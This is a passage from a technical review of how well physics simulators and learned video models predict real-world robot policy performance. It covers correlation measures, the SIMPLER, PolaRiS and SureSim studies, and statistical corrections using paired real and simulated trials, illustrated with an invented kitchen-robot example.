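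$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(S_i - \bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\bar{S}$ are the averages. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and −1 for a perfect falling one.

*Spearman's rank correlation* uses only the order of the policies. If $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's real and simulated ranks, and there are no ties, then

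$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}.$$

The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), the ranking measure in the *SimFoundry* results, also accounts for how much each ranking mistake matters. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies, so lower is better.

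Here is an example with three invented policies:

| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Largest real difference from a misranked policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

The simulator ranks B above A, though A is better by 0.20 in reality. It ranks both correctly relative to C. The MMRV is therefore $(0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3 = 0.13$. The Pearson correlation is 0.66 and the rank correlation is 0.5.

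If A's real score were 0.61 instead of 0.80, the simulator's mistake would hardly matter, and the MMRV would fall to 0.007. The rank correlation would still be 0.5, because it ignores the size of the differences. Pearson correlation can be low even when the ranking is perfect, if the relationship between simulated and real scores is a curve instead of a line. MMRV is low whenever the policies have similar real scores. If those scores are all within 0.05 of each other, MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even if the simulator ranks the policies in reverse order.

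None of the three measures would change if every simulated score rose by 0.10, so the reviewer should also report the size of the errors. In the example, the simulated scores average less than 0.02 below the real ones, but the individual errors are −0.10, +0.15 and −0.10.

### The SIMPLER experiments

Kadian and colleagues used correlation to check a navigation simulator in 2019. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues did the same for robot arms and introduced MMRV. Their simulator, SIMPLER, approximates two common laboratory set-ups. They placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated robot and matched the colours of the arm and objects to real images. They also tuned the simulated motors until recorded commands moved the simulated arm along nearly the same path as the real one.

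Li and colleagues ran more than 1,500 paired evaluations with two robots on eight kinds of task. The average success rates below come from their published results for each policy.

| Task | Policies | Real trials per policy | Average real success | Average simulated success | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 6 | 75 | 64% | 52% | 0.976 | 0.031 |
| Move one object near another | 6 | 60 | 46% | 33% | 0.855 | 0.111 |
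| Open or close a drawer | 6 | 54 | 52% | 42% | 0.915 | 0.055 |
| Open a drawer and put an apple in it | 6 | 27 | 14% | 7% | 0.969 | 0.000 |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 3 | 24 | 25% | 20% | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 3 | 24 | 11% | 7% | 0.575 | 0.111 |
| Stack two blocks | 3 | 24 | 4% | 1% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 3 | 24 | 22% | 33% | 0.990 | 0.000 |

The operators stopped one policy's real drawer trials after two because they feared the policy would damage the robot. The study scored it as zero.

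The perfect correlation for stacking blocks means very little because it comes from only two distinct points, which a straight line always fits. Two of the three policies never succeeded in simulation or in reality, so their points coincide. The third succeeded in 3 of 24 real trials.

The result for picking up a can is better evidence, but it depends heavily on including two of the six policies that were much worse than the rest, which the simulator identified correctly. Among the other four, the correlation is only 0.62. The policy with the highest real success rate, 92%, came third in simulation, behind one that succeeded in 85% of real trials. With 75 trials each, the difference between those two real success rates could easily be chance.

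On the task of moving objects, the MMRV of 0.111 comes from a single pair of policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order. Octo-Base succeeded in 35% of real trials, and a barely trained version of another policy, RT-1, succeeded in 2%. In simulation, Octo-Base scored 4% and RT-1 scored 5%. Something in the simulator lowered Octo-Base's score much more than the other policies' scores, and an error that uneven can reverse a ranking.

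Li and colleagues also used SIMPLER to predict how the colours of the robot's arm would affect two policies. In simulation, Octo-Base's success in picking up a can varied from 0% to 29% with arm colour, while RT-1-X's varied only from 51% to 65%. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base fell from 29% to 0% and RT-1-X from 76% to 52%. The simulation correctly predicted that arm colour could make Octo-Base fail completely, but in the real trials RT-1-X lost almost as many percentage points.

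SIMPLER did less well with the five newer policies in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, where its average Pearson correlation was 0.40. The robot and many of the tasks were also different, so the newer policies may not fully explain the weaker result. Still, a tester can't assume that a simulator's correlation will hold for policies or tasks outside the original check.

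### PolaRiS and extra training in simulation

SIMPLER's fixed background photographs don't work for policies that use a wrist camera, because the view changes as the arm moves. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by reconstructing the whole scene in 3D from a video of two to five minutes. It reports 600 real runs and over 93,000 simulated ones. The main comparison tested five policies in six environments, running each policy 20 times per environment in reality and 50 times in simulation, so it needed only 1,500 of the simulated runs.

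The real and simulated trials used the same step-by-step scoring. A person scored the real runs and a program scored the simulated ones. For cleaning a pan, a policy earned points for reaching for the sponge, lifting it and moving it into the pan. The results therefore reflect progress as well as success, so a policy that always reached for the sponge but never lifted it would still earn some points.

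The reconstructed scenes alone weren't good enough to rank the policies accurately. To find out why, *PolaRiS* (2025) combined real and simulated parts in the same run. When a policy received real camera images while the robot followed simulated movements, its performance didn't drop. With simulated images and real movements, performance dropped by about 25% over three tasks. The test covered only one policy, but it suggests that images caused more of the error than physics did.

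Jain and colleagues therefore briefly trained every policy further before the simulated test, a step they call *co-training*. They collected about 350 simulated demonstrations in 15 other scenes and mixed one part of this data with nine parts of the original robot data. A few hundred training steps raised the correlation considerably, and the main experiments used 1,000 steps. Much longer training lowered the correlation again.

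With co-training, the Pearson correlation ranged from 0.81 to about 0.99 across the six environments. The paper also reports an average of 0.83, which is too low to be the plain average of those six figures. The researchers probably calculated it from the resampled episodes they used to estimate uncertainty, since resampling adds noise. They also trained the same policies on LIBERO, where nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%. The policies' real-world scores ranged from poor to good, so LIBERO scores hardly distinguished them.

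The real scores come from the original policies, while the simulated scores come from the co-trained versions. The comparison can still predict a ranking if the extra training affects all policies in roughly the same way. The effect wasn't completely uniform, since one policy, based on a model called PaliGemma, did much worse in simulation relative to its real score than the others. To use this method, the invented reviewer would also need the company's training data and permission to retrain its policy.

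### What a high correlation can hide

Neither study used more than six policies for any one correlation. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation comes from Fisher's transformation:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\right).$$

For a measured correlation of 0.9, this gives:

| Policies | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
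| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The formula gives no interval for three policies. It also assumes the policies are a random sample from a larger population, with scores that roughly follow a bell curve. Researchers choose their policies deliberately, so the intervals are only a rough guide.

PolaRiS scores had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on RoboArena, a large real-world benchmark, but RoboArena had results for only four of the five policies. With so few policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to nearly 1. *RoboWorld* (2026), which tests policies in a learned video model, reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena for eight policies. Its interval is about 0.94 to 0.998, so a small set of policies can be informative if the agreement is close enough.

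Running more episodes makes each score more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of policies compared. Jain and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling episodes, as did *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), a study of predicting real performance from errors on recorded data. Such intervals measure uncertainty for the policies in the study and are of little use for judging how well the simulator will rank others.

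Some studies get more points by pooling tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, calculates each correlation over 16 combinations of method and task. Lu and colleagues likewise pooled results from different levels of novelty to check WorldComposer. Pooling can produce a high correlation simply because some tasks are harder than others. In this invented example, the simulator ranks the policies in exactly the wrong order on both tasks:

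| Policy | Easy task, real | Easy task, simulated | Hard task, real | Hard task, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 85% | 85% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 80% | 90% | 20% | 30% |

The correlation is −1 within each task, but 0.96 over all six points. Reporting each task separately avoids this misleading pooled correlation. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) does this, reporting a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real episodes, and less certain results for opening and closing things.

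Simulated scores can also be heavily biased even when they correlate highly with real ones, as on SimFoundry's harder tasks. If a simulator added 12 percentage points to every policy's score, all three measures would be perfect, but an arm that succeeds in 78% of real kitchens would score 90% in simulation. In the SIMPLER experiments, the simulated averages were instead lower than the real ones on seven of the eight tasks.

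A simulator that agrees well with real trials on one measure may not agree on another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four matched settings, with 30 real and 30 simulated runs of each policy per setting. The pooled correlation between real and simulated results was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same unsafe behaviour, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer, appeared in both real and simulated runs, but not equally often. A reviewer who has checked the simulator's success rates would still need to check its safety violation rates separately before relying on them.

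As the replayed rope-threading episodes showed, averages can match even when many individual outcomes differ. Suppose the invented arm succeeds in 80 of 100 real kitchens and in 80 of their simulated versions. If its real and simulated failures are unrelated, the two results will still agree in about 68 kitchens, but only about 4 of the 20 simulated failures will also be real failures. The simulator then gives the right average success rate but doesn't help find the kitchens where the arm will fail.

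The reviewer should count how many kitchens gave each of the four combinations of real and simulated outcomes. She should also repeat some of the real trials, because an arm that behaves partly at random won't always get the same result twice in the same kitchen. If two real runs disagree in 15% of kitchens, she can't expect a simulated run to match a real one in much more than 85% of them.

Tuning can make any of these measures misleadingly good. Suppose a tester scores eight policies under 22 unrelated simulator settings, and none of the simulated scores are related to the real ones. The best of the 22 correlations will typically be about 0.7 by chance. Kadian and colleagues suggested tuning simulator settings to raise the correlation, and they also chose the best of 22 combinations. The effect of chance was probably smaller in their case because the combinations were variations on one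 simulator.

### When a ranking is enough

Li and colleagues argue that a simulator only has to rank policies in the same order as real trials do, without reproducing their real success rates, because developers mainly want to know whether a change makes a policy better. They don't propose to replace real tests.

There is some evidence that simulator errors can change policies' scores without changing their ranking. When Li and colleagues varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and changed the gripper's friction eightfold, the correlation stayed between 0.957 and 0.990, although some success rates changed by up to 15%. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports that replacing a banana with five other objects changed the success rates in REALM but not the order of the policies.

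A simulator can be much better at ranking policies than at estimating their success rates. Nishizawa and colleagues compared two policies on each of three tasks in three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated runs per policy. The policy that scored better in simulation also scored better in the real trials in eight of nine comparisons, but the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average.

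The simulator's score of eight out of nine also comes from a small sample. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 52% to nearly 100%. Some of the real rankings may be wrong too, because a few lucky runs can reverse the order of two closely matched policies (*AnyRank*, 2026).

A simulated ranking is enough when a developer has to choose among several policies, those policies resemble the ones in the paired trials, and the simulated differences are larger than the simulator's usual errors. The ranking is less reliable when developers train or select policies for their simulated scores, because the top-ranked policy may be the one that best exploits a simulator fault.

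The invented company's claim is about a success rate, so a ranking can support it only if it includes a policy whose real success rate is known. Suppose many real trials have shown that another policy succeeds in at least 90% of buyers' kitchens. If the company's arm clearly beats that policy in a simulator that ranks such policies reliably, the reviewer has some evidence for the claim. Without a reference policy, she has to use the arm's own paired trials to estimate the error in its simulated score and correct for it.

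## Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

If paired trials show that a simulator's scores are too high, the reviewer can subtract the error. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. They have also used it to classify galaxies, where people label a few images and a computer model labels the rest.

Suppose the invented arm succeeds in 282 of 300 simulated kitchens, or 94%. The reviewer then runs the arm once in each of 60 other real kitchens and once in each kitchen's simulated copy. The arm succeeds in 57 of the copies (95%) and 51 of the real kitchens (85%), so the simulator overestimated its success rate by 10 percentage points. Subtracting 10 points from 94% gives a corrected estimate of 84%.

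Let $S'_j$ be the simulated outcome in the $j$-th of $N$ unpaired kitchens, and let $S_i$ and $Y_i$ be the simulated and real outcomes in the $i$-th of $n$ paired ones. The estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S'_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - S_i)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would equal the true success rate on average if she repeated the whole test many times. The simulator's expected score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

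$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] = \mathbb{E}[S] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

This is true even of a very bad simulator. If the arm failed in every simulated kitchen, the estimate would equal its success rate in the 60 real kitchens.

### What the correction assumes

The two simulated averages cancel only if both sets of kitchens come from the same distribution. That distribution also has to be the one the company's claim is about, or the scenario error remains. The reviewer could get layouts and photographs of 360 kitchens from randomly chosen buyers, simulate all of them, and pick 60 at random to visit.

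If she visits only the kitchens that are easiest to copy in the simulator, her correction could be too small. Suppose a fifth of buyers' kitchens have wet worktops, and the simulator overestimates the arm's success rate by 30 points in those and by 5 points in dry ones. The average error is 10 points, so she should report 84%. If she visited only dry kitchens, she would subtract 5 points and report 89%.

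She also has to build every simulated kitchen the same way. If she built the 60 copies from careful scans and the other 300 from rough floor plans, the policy's simulated scores might differ between the two sets, and that difference would bias the estimate.

Badithela and colleagues had trouble meeting this condition when testing SureSim, their version of prediction-powered inference for robots. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The extra simulations used up to about 2,100 objects from an existing library, leaving out those with no counterpart among the real objects. In one experiment, the average simulated score was 0.820 with the paired objects and 0.772 with the library objects, which lowered the estimate of the policy's real score from 0.825 to about 0.78. This gap could be due to chance, but if the library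 objects are harder to pick up than the real ones, the estimate is too low. The researchers say that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

### When simulation makes the estimate more precise

An unbiased estimate can still be less precise than one from the real trials alone. Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. This correlation is across scenarios for a single policy, unlike the correlations across policies in the previous section. The variance of one real-minus-simulated difference is

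$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - S) = \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_S^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_S.$$

If both standard deviations equal $\sigma$, this becomes $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With unlimited simulation, the simulated average adds no uncertainty, so the corrected estimate has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. The average of the $n$ real trials alone has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The corrected estimate is therefore more precise only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, its variance is 40% higher than that of the real trials alone.

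With limited simulation, the correlation has to be even higher, above $0.5 + n/(2N)$, which is 0.6 for 60 pairs and 300 other kitchens. SureSim avoids this extra requirement by averaging the simulated scores over all $n + N$ scenarios, including the paired ones.

When the standard deviations differ, the threshold with unlimited simulation is $\sigma_S/(2\sigma_Y)$. The invented arm fails less often in simulation, so its simulated outcomes vary less than its real ones, and the threshold is only about 0.31.

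The reviewer's totals of 57 and 51 successes don't determine the correlation, which depends on whether the simulated and real failures happen in the same kitchens. Here are two possibilities:

| | Weak agreement | Best possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fails only in reality | 8 | 6 |
| Fails only in simulation | 2 | 0 |
| Fails in both | 1 | 3 |
| Succeeds in both | 49 | 51 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 0.55 |
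| Corrected estimate | 84% | 84% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 74–94% | 76–92% |

The 60 real trials alone give an estimate of 85%, with an interval of 76–94%. With weak agreement between simulated and real results, the reviewer would have done better to ignore the simulator.

To calculate the first interval, she scores each pair as −1 if the arm failed only in reality, +1 if it failed only in simulation, and 0 otherwise. The average is −0.1 and the variance is $10/60 - 0.1^2 = 0.157$. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then

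$$\sqrt{\frac{0.157}{60} + \frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{300}} = 0.053,$$

and 1.96 times this is about 10 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first term. With the best possible agreement, the variance of the differences is 0.09 and the margin is 8 points. Even an unlimited number of extra simulated kitchens would reduce that margin only to 7.6.

The 300 simulated kitchens alone would have supported the company's 90% claim, but the corrected intervals neither support it nor rule it out. If the best pattern of agreement continued, the reviewer would need about 120 pairs to bring the upper end of the interval down to 90%, or about 100 pairs with 3,000 other simulated kitchens. The corrected intervals are rough because they depend on so few disagreements.

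### The SureSim experiments

Badithela and colleagues calculated their intervals with the betting-based method described earlier, so the intervals are valid even with few trials. They tested two policies on a real Franka robot arm and in a physics simulator. The first was a *diffusion policy*, which produces a movement by starting with random numbers and removing the noise in steps. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could do the same with other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further to put seven different objects in a box.

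Both policies earned partial credit, for example 0.5 for a successful grasp. The researchers drew 60 of the 120 objects at random, calculated a 90% interval, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows averages over the draws. In the last two rows, which are for π0, the object started in one of four positions, or in one of the three easier ones.

| Policy | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
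|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. Each trial of this policy was the average of five runs with one object, so 60 trials took 300 runs on the real robot.

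The variances in the table suggest that much larger savings should be possible, about 48% for the diffusion policy and 35% for π0. The actual savings were probably smaller because the width of a betting-based interval depends on the range of possible values as well as on the variance. SureSim multiplies each real-minus-simulated difference by $(n+N)/n$ to combine it with the unpaired scores. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, a single value could range from about −13 to 14, while a real score is always between 0 and 1.

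In the last row, π0 nearly always succeeded, so its real scores had almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The differences varied twice as much as the real scores. The same could happen with any very reliable policy unless the simulator identifies the few scenarios where the policy fails. A developer whose arm succeeds 98% of the time may therefore save fewer real trials than one whose arm succeeds half the time.

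To raise the correlation, the researchers used the same random seed in the real and simulated runs, because diffusion policies are partly random. They also simulated 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square around each real one and averaged the scores. The hypothetical reviewer could simulate 20 slightly different versions of each kitchen. An arm that succeeded in 12 of them would get a simulated score of 0.6, which is more informative for a borderline kitchen than a single pass or fail. She would have to do the same for the unpaired kitchens.

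The reviewer can start with the paired trials to check how well the simulator agrees with reality before running thousands of simulations. But if she calculates one 95% interval with the simulator and another without it, and reports the narrower one, her error rate can exceed 5%. One version of SureSim solves this by dividing the permitted error rate between the two intervals, with three quarters for the combined one and a quarter for the one from real trials alone. The probability that both intervals contain the true value is then at least 95%, so she can report whichever is narrower.

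### Adjusting how much the simulator counts

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the simulator's whole error, even if the simulated outcomes are mostly noise. The method of *control variates* multiplies the simulated scores by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\hat{R}_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - \beta S_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \beta S'_j.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the corrected estimate from before, and with $\beta = 0$ it is the average of the real trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robots and driverless cars in *Sim2Val*. They show that the best coefficient is

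$$\beta = \frac{N}{N+n} \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S, Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)},$$

which gives the estimate a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

With the best coefficient, any correlation other than zero makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a tester would need 100 real trials without a simulator. If real and simulated outcomes vary equally and simulation is unlimited, she needs this many to get the same precision with each method:

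| Correlation | Full correction ($\beta = 1$) | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

In the invented kitchens with weak agreement, the best coefficient is about 0.16, and using it reduces the margin from 10 points to 9, which matches the margin for the real trials alone. With the best possible agreement, the best coefficient is about 0.75, and the margin falls from 8.1 points to 7.8.

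The largest savings in real trials came from a driving simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. Luo and colleagues compared 138 real passes through intersections with their simulated copies and added 781 more simulated passes. This reduced the variance of their estimate of the distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%. Real drives alone would have needed 807 passes for the same precision. The correlation between real and simulated distances was above 0.9, probably in part because a reconstructed drive starts with the same road and traffic as the real one. A robot arm's success or failure is harder to predict, because a grasp can depend on a few millimetres.

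The simulator was much less useful in a test of a four-legged robot's ability to move at a commanded velocity. Across 200 pairs, the correlation between the real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and using the simulator reduced the variance by less than 1%. The researchers then trained a small neural network on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. On the remaining pairs, the correlation between its predictions and the real errors was 0.62. Much of the improvement may have come from the commanded velocity, which is known without a simulator.

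Luo and colleagues say that without simulation, they would have needed 38% more real trials to match their best result in this test. This figure seems to leave out the trials used to train the network. According to the variances they report, about 213 real trials would have given the same precision as their 200, only 6% more.

### Why tuned intervals can be too narrow

In practice, the tester has to estimate $\beta$ and the variance from the same few pairs. If the simulated and real results agree unusually well in those pairs, the estimated variance will be too low and the interval too narrow. Luo and colleagues note that estimating the coefficient from the same data introduces a very small bias, and that using separate data removes it. Badithela and colleagues reply that even an unbiased estimate of the variance will sometimes be too low, so the stated confidence level is still not guaranteed.

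Badithela and colleagues tested control-variate intervals on artificial data with a known average and 100 pairs. As the number of extra simulated results grew, the intervals contained the true average less often than they should have, which tended to happen when they were narrower than SureSim's. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, but the test was fair in this respect because anyone can count how often an interval misses a known average. The real-robot experiments couldn't provide this check because nobody knows the policies' true average scores.

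Control-variate intervals can also be too wide to be useful when a tester needs very high confidence, for example for a safety claim. *Sim2Val* gives Chebyshev's inequality as one option for computing the interval. It makes few assumptions about the data and multiplies the standard error by $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. At 95% confidence the multiplier is 4.5, compared with 1.96 for the usual normal approximation. At 99.99% it is 100, compared with 3.9.

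### Using a simulator without pairs

Matched pairs can be hard or impossible to get, as Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. For example, a tester may have a general kitchen simulator but no way to copy a particular buyer's kitchen. *X4Val* (2026) describes a method that learns to predict real results from unpaired data, such as simulations and old logs, and uses the predictions as control variates. The paper reports variance reductions of up to 38.4% in driving and robot-arm tests. Chen and Weng object that the method still needs a prediction for every real trial and that its guarantee holds only for large samples.

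Their own method uses simulators to set the gambler's stakes in a betting-based interval, instead of relying only on earlier real scores, which are few at the start. Chen and Weng use a bank of simulators, each with its own prediction of the average score and the variance. After each real trial, they give more weight to the simulators that predicted the result better. If $m$ and $v$ are the weighted average prediction and variance, the stake against a candidate success rate $\mu$ is

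$$\lambda = \kappa\,\frac{m - \mu}{v + (m-\mu)^2},$$

where $\kappa$, at most 1, controls how boldly the gambler bets.

Suppose the reviewer's simulators predict a success rate of 80% and she wants to know whether 90% is still plausible. With $\kappa = 1$, the stake is about −0.59, which is a bet on failure. Each real failure multiplies the money by 1.53, and each success by 0.94. If the simulators are right, she can expect to reject 90% after roughly 80 real kitchens. With the 9 failures and 51 successes from the earlier example, and the same stake throughout, the money would roughly double, but it must grow twentyfold to reject 90%.

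Only real outcomes change the gambler's money, so the stated confidence holds even if every simulator is wrong. A bad simulator leads to bad bets and a wider interval. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower than those of earlier methods on average, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. At best, though, a simulator used this way gives the gambler the true average and variance from the start. It can't remove variation between real outcomes the way paired trials with a well-matched simulator can. A tester who can get pairs with a correlation of 0.9 should probably use them.

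### Corrections for particular kinds of kitchen

The correction of 10 points is an average and may be wrong for any one kind of kitchen. In the example with wet worktops, the simulator's error is 30 points in wet kitchens and 5 in dry ones. A random sample of 60 kitchens would include about 12 wet ones. Even if every disagreement in those 12 were a success in simulation and a failure in reality, the correction for wet kitchens would have a margin of error of about 26 points.

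The reviewer could visit 30 wet kitchens and 30 dry ones instead, which reduces that margin to about 16 points. Badithela and colleagues suggest a similar extension of SureSim, with more real trials where the simulator's errors are larger. She then has to weight the two corrections by how common each kind of kitchen is:

$$0.2 \times (-30) + 0.8 \times (-5) = -10.$$

A plain average over her 60 pairs would give −17.5 and lower the estimate from 84% to 76.5%.

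No choice of weights will correct for real failures that are too rare to appear in the paired trials. If the arm breaks a glass in 1 of every 100,000 real kitchens and never in the simulator, 60 pairs will almost certainly show perfect agreement. Luo and colleagues warn that their method estimates average performance and may not fully capture safety-critical concerns.

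## Testing inside learned video models

A *world model*, or action-conditioned video model, is a neural network trained on recordings of robots. It predicts what the cameras will show next if the robot makes a given movement. It can start from a photograph, whereas Badithela and colleagues needed a 3D model of the object before they could simulate a trial.

To test the invented arm this way, the reviewer photographs a worktop and gives the policy the photograph and an instruction. The policy chooses an action, the video model generates the next image, and the policy uses that image to choose its next action. If $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $g$ the instruction, each step is

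$$a_t = \pi(o_t, g), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(o_{t+1} \mid o_0, \dots, o_t, a_t),$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the video model learned. The test is therefore closed-loop. At the end, a person or another model watches the video and decides whether the mug is in the box.

Learned video models mainly save work in building scenes. Nobody has to model the mug's shape, set its mass, or write special physics for rope and piles of small objects. But the model has no friction value for the reviewer to change, so she can't run the sensitivity analysis described earlier. It also doesn't keep a list of object positions that a program could use to check for success.

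### Comparisons with real trials

Three studies tested policies both in video models and on real robots, then compared the results. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. The resulting model generates four camera views at once.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model for each task. One person could record a task's roughly 600 training episodes in about six hours, and training took about 18 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The team tested finished and partly trained policies on pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile.

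*RoboWorld* took the opening images of real episodes from the RoboArena benchmark and ran the same eight policies from those images in a video model. The test used about 100 GPU hours, or 86 seconds per episode.

| | Veo simulator | Interactive World Simulator | RoboWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 8 | Versions of 4 kinds | 8 |
| Test situations | 80 combinations of scene and instruction | 20 starting arrangements for each of 4 tasks | RoboArena starting images, 4,186 episodes in all |
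| Episode length | 8 seconds | 200 or 600 steps | 30 seconds |
| Scoring | People, pass or fail | Progress on the task | A vision-language model, 0 to 5 |
| Agreement with real trials | Ranking accurate, success rates too low | Strong correlation, scores slightly too high on 3 tasks | Correlation of 0.989 |

RoboWorld's scores agreed more closely with the real ones as the number of trials increased, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of tasks and scenes. As with the earlier simulators, though, a high correlation doesn't show that the success rates are accurate.

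Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *WorldFailBench*. They tested seven video models on 20 tasks for a two-armed robot, running each of five policies for 50 episodes per task. Their main comparison was with a physics simulator, not with real robots. The best video model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, while the other six models had average correlations between −0.31 and 0.26. Two runs of the physics simulator had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

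The two studies used different models and also calculated agreement differently. RoboWorld averaged each policy's score over many tasks, while Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation within each task and then averaged the correlations. A model may therefore rank policies well overall but badly on the one task a buyer cares about.

Developers of driverless cars are working on similar tests. Choromanski and colleagues mention the company Wayve, which has combined a world model with edited scenes to evaluate safety. A world model for driving has to generate other drivers' reactions as well as the view of the road, so the earlier doubts about simulated traffic apply here too.

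### Objects that vanish and errors that build up

Nothing in a video model guarantees that objects persist or stay solid. In one Veo video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. In RoboWorld, scenes were usually stable until the robot touched an object, which then sometimes broke apart or changed into an unrecognisable shape.

The reviewer can use a program to count the objects in each frame and flag any that appear, disappear or overlap. She can also compare camera views. If the side camera shows the mug next to the gripper but the wrist camera doesn't show the mug, the video is faulty. She should look most closely at moments of contact.

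She then has to decide how to score the faulty episodes. Suppose the arm succeeds in 255 of 300 generated videos and clearly fails in 15, and the object breaks apart in the other 30. Leaving out those 30 gives a success rate of 94%, but if objects break apart mostly during difficult grasps, this removes the hardest episodes. Counting all 30 as failures gives 85% and counting them all as successes gives 95%, and reporting that range is safer than reporting 94%.

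Faults also become more likely in longer episodes, because the model predicts each image from images it generated earlier. If each second has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, 92% of 8-second episodes will have none, but only 55% of 60-second episodes will. The invented arm has 60 seconds to finish, so results from the 8-second Veo test may not apply to it.

Developers can train a video model to cope with its own errors. Wang and colleagues added a little noise to the earlier images during training, and their model then ran stably for more than ten minutes. The model in *RoboWorld* trained partly on its own imperfect predictions. But a stable video can still be wrong. In a small experiment for *RoboWorld*, two other methods that trained on generated images produced plausible videos that followed the robot's actions less accurately.

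A tester can measure how a video model's errors grow by replaying the commands from a real episode in the model and comparing the generated images with the recorded ones, second by second. *RoboWorld* did this for 256 episodes, generating 20 seconds of video for each. The recordings need to be at least as long as the planned test episodes.

### Failures that come out as successes

Robot recordings often show mostly successful attempts, so a video model may learn that a gripper near an object usually lifts it. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton. The video model's instruction said that the lift would fail, but the model generated a clean lift.

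The problem can arise even if the training data records every outcome correctly. Suppose the data contains only one action for each situation, so that $a = \pi(x)$ in situation $x$. For any predictor $f(x, a)$, there is another that ignores the action,

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

and fits the data equally well. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, use this argument to explain why training may not teach a model what would happen after a different action. It doesn't prove that a trained network will ignore actions, since the network may learn about them from similar situations.

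They tested for the problem by altering successful robot movements, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. They ran each altered movement in a physics simulator to see whether it still succeeded. The model they tested predicts both images and a score for expected success. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it gave 79% of the 484 failed movements a score above 0.5. The average score was 0.601 for failed movements and 0.603 for the successful originals, so the scores hardly distinguished the two groups.

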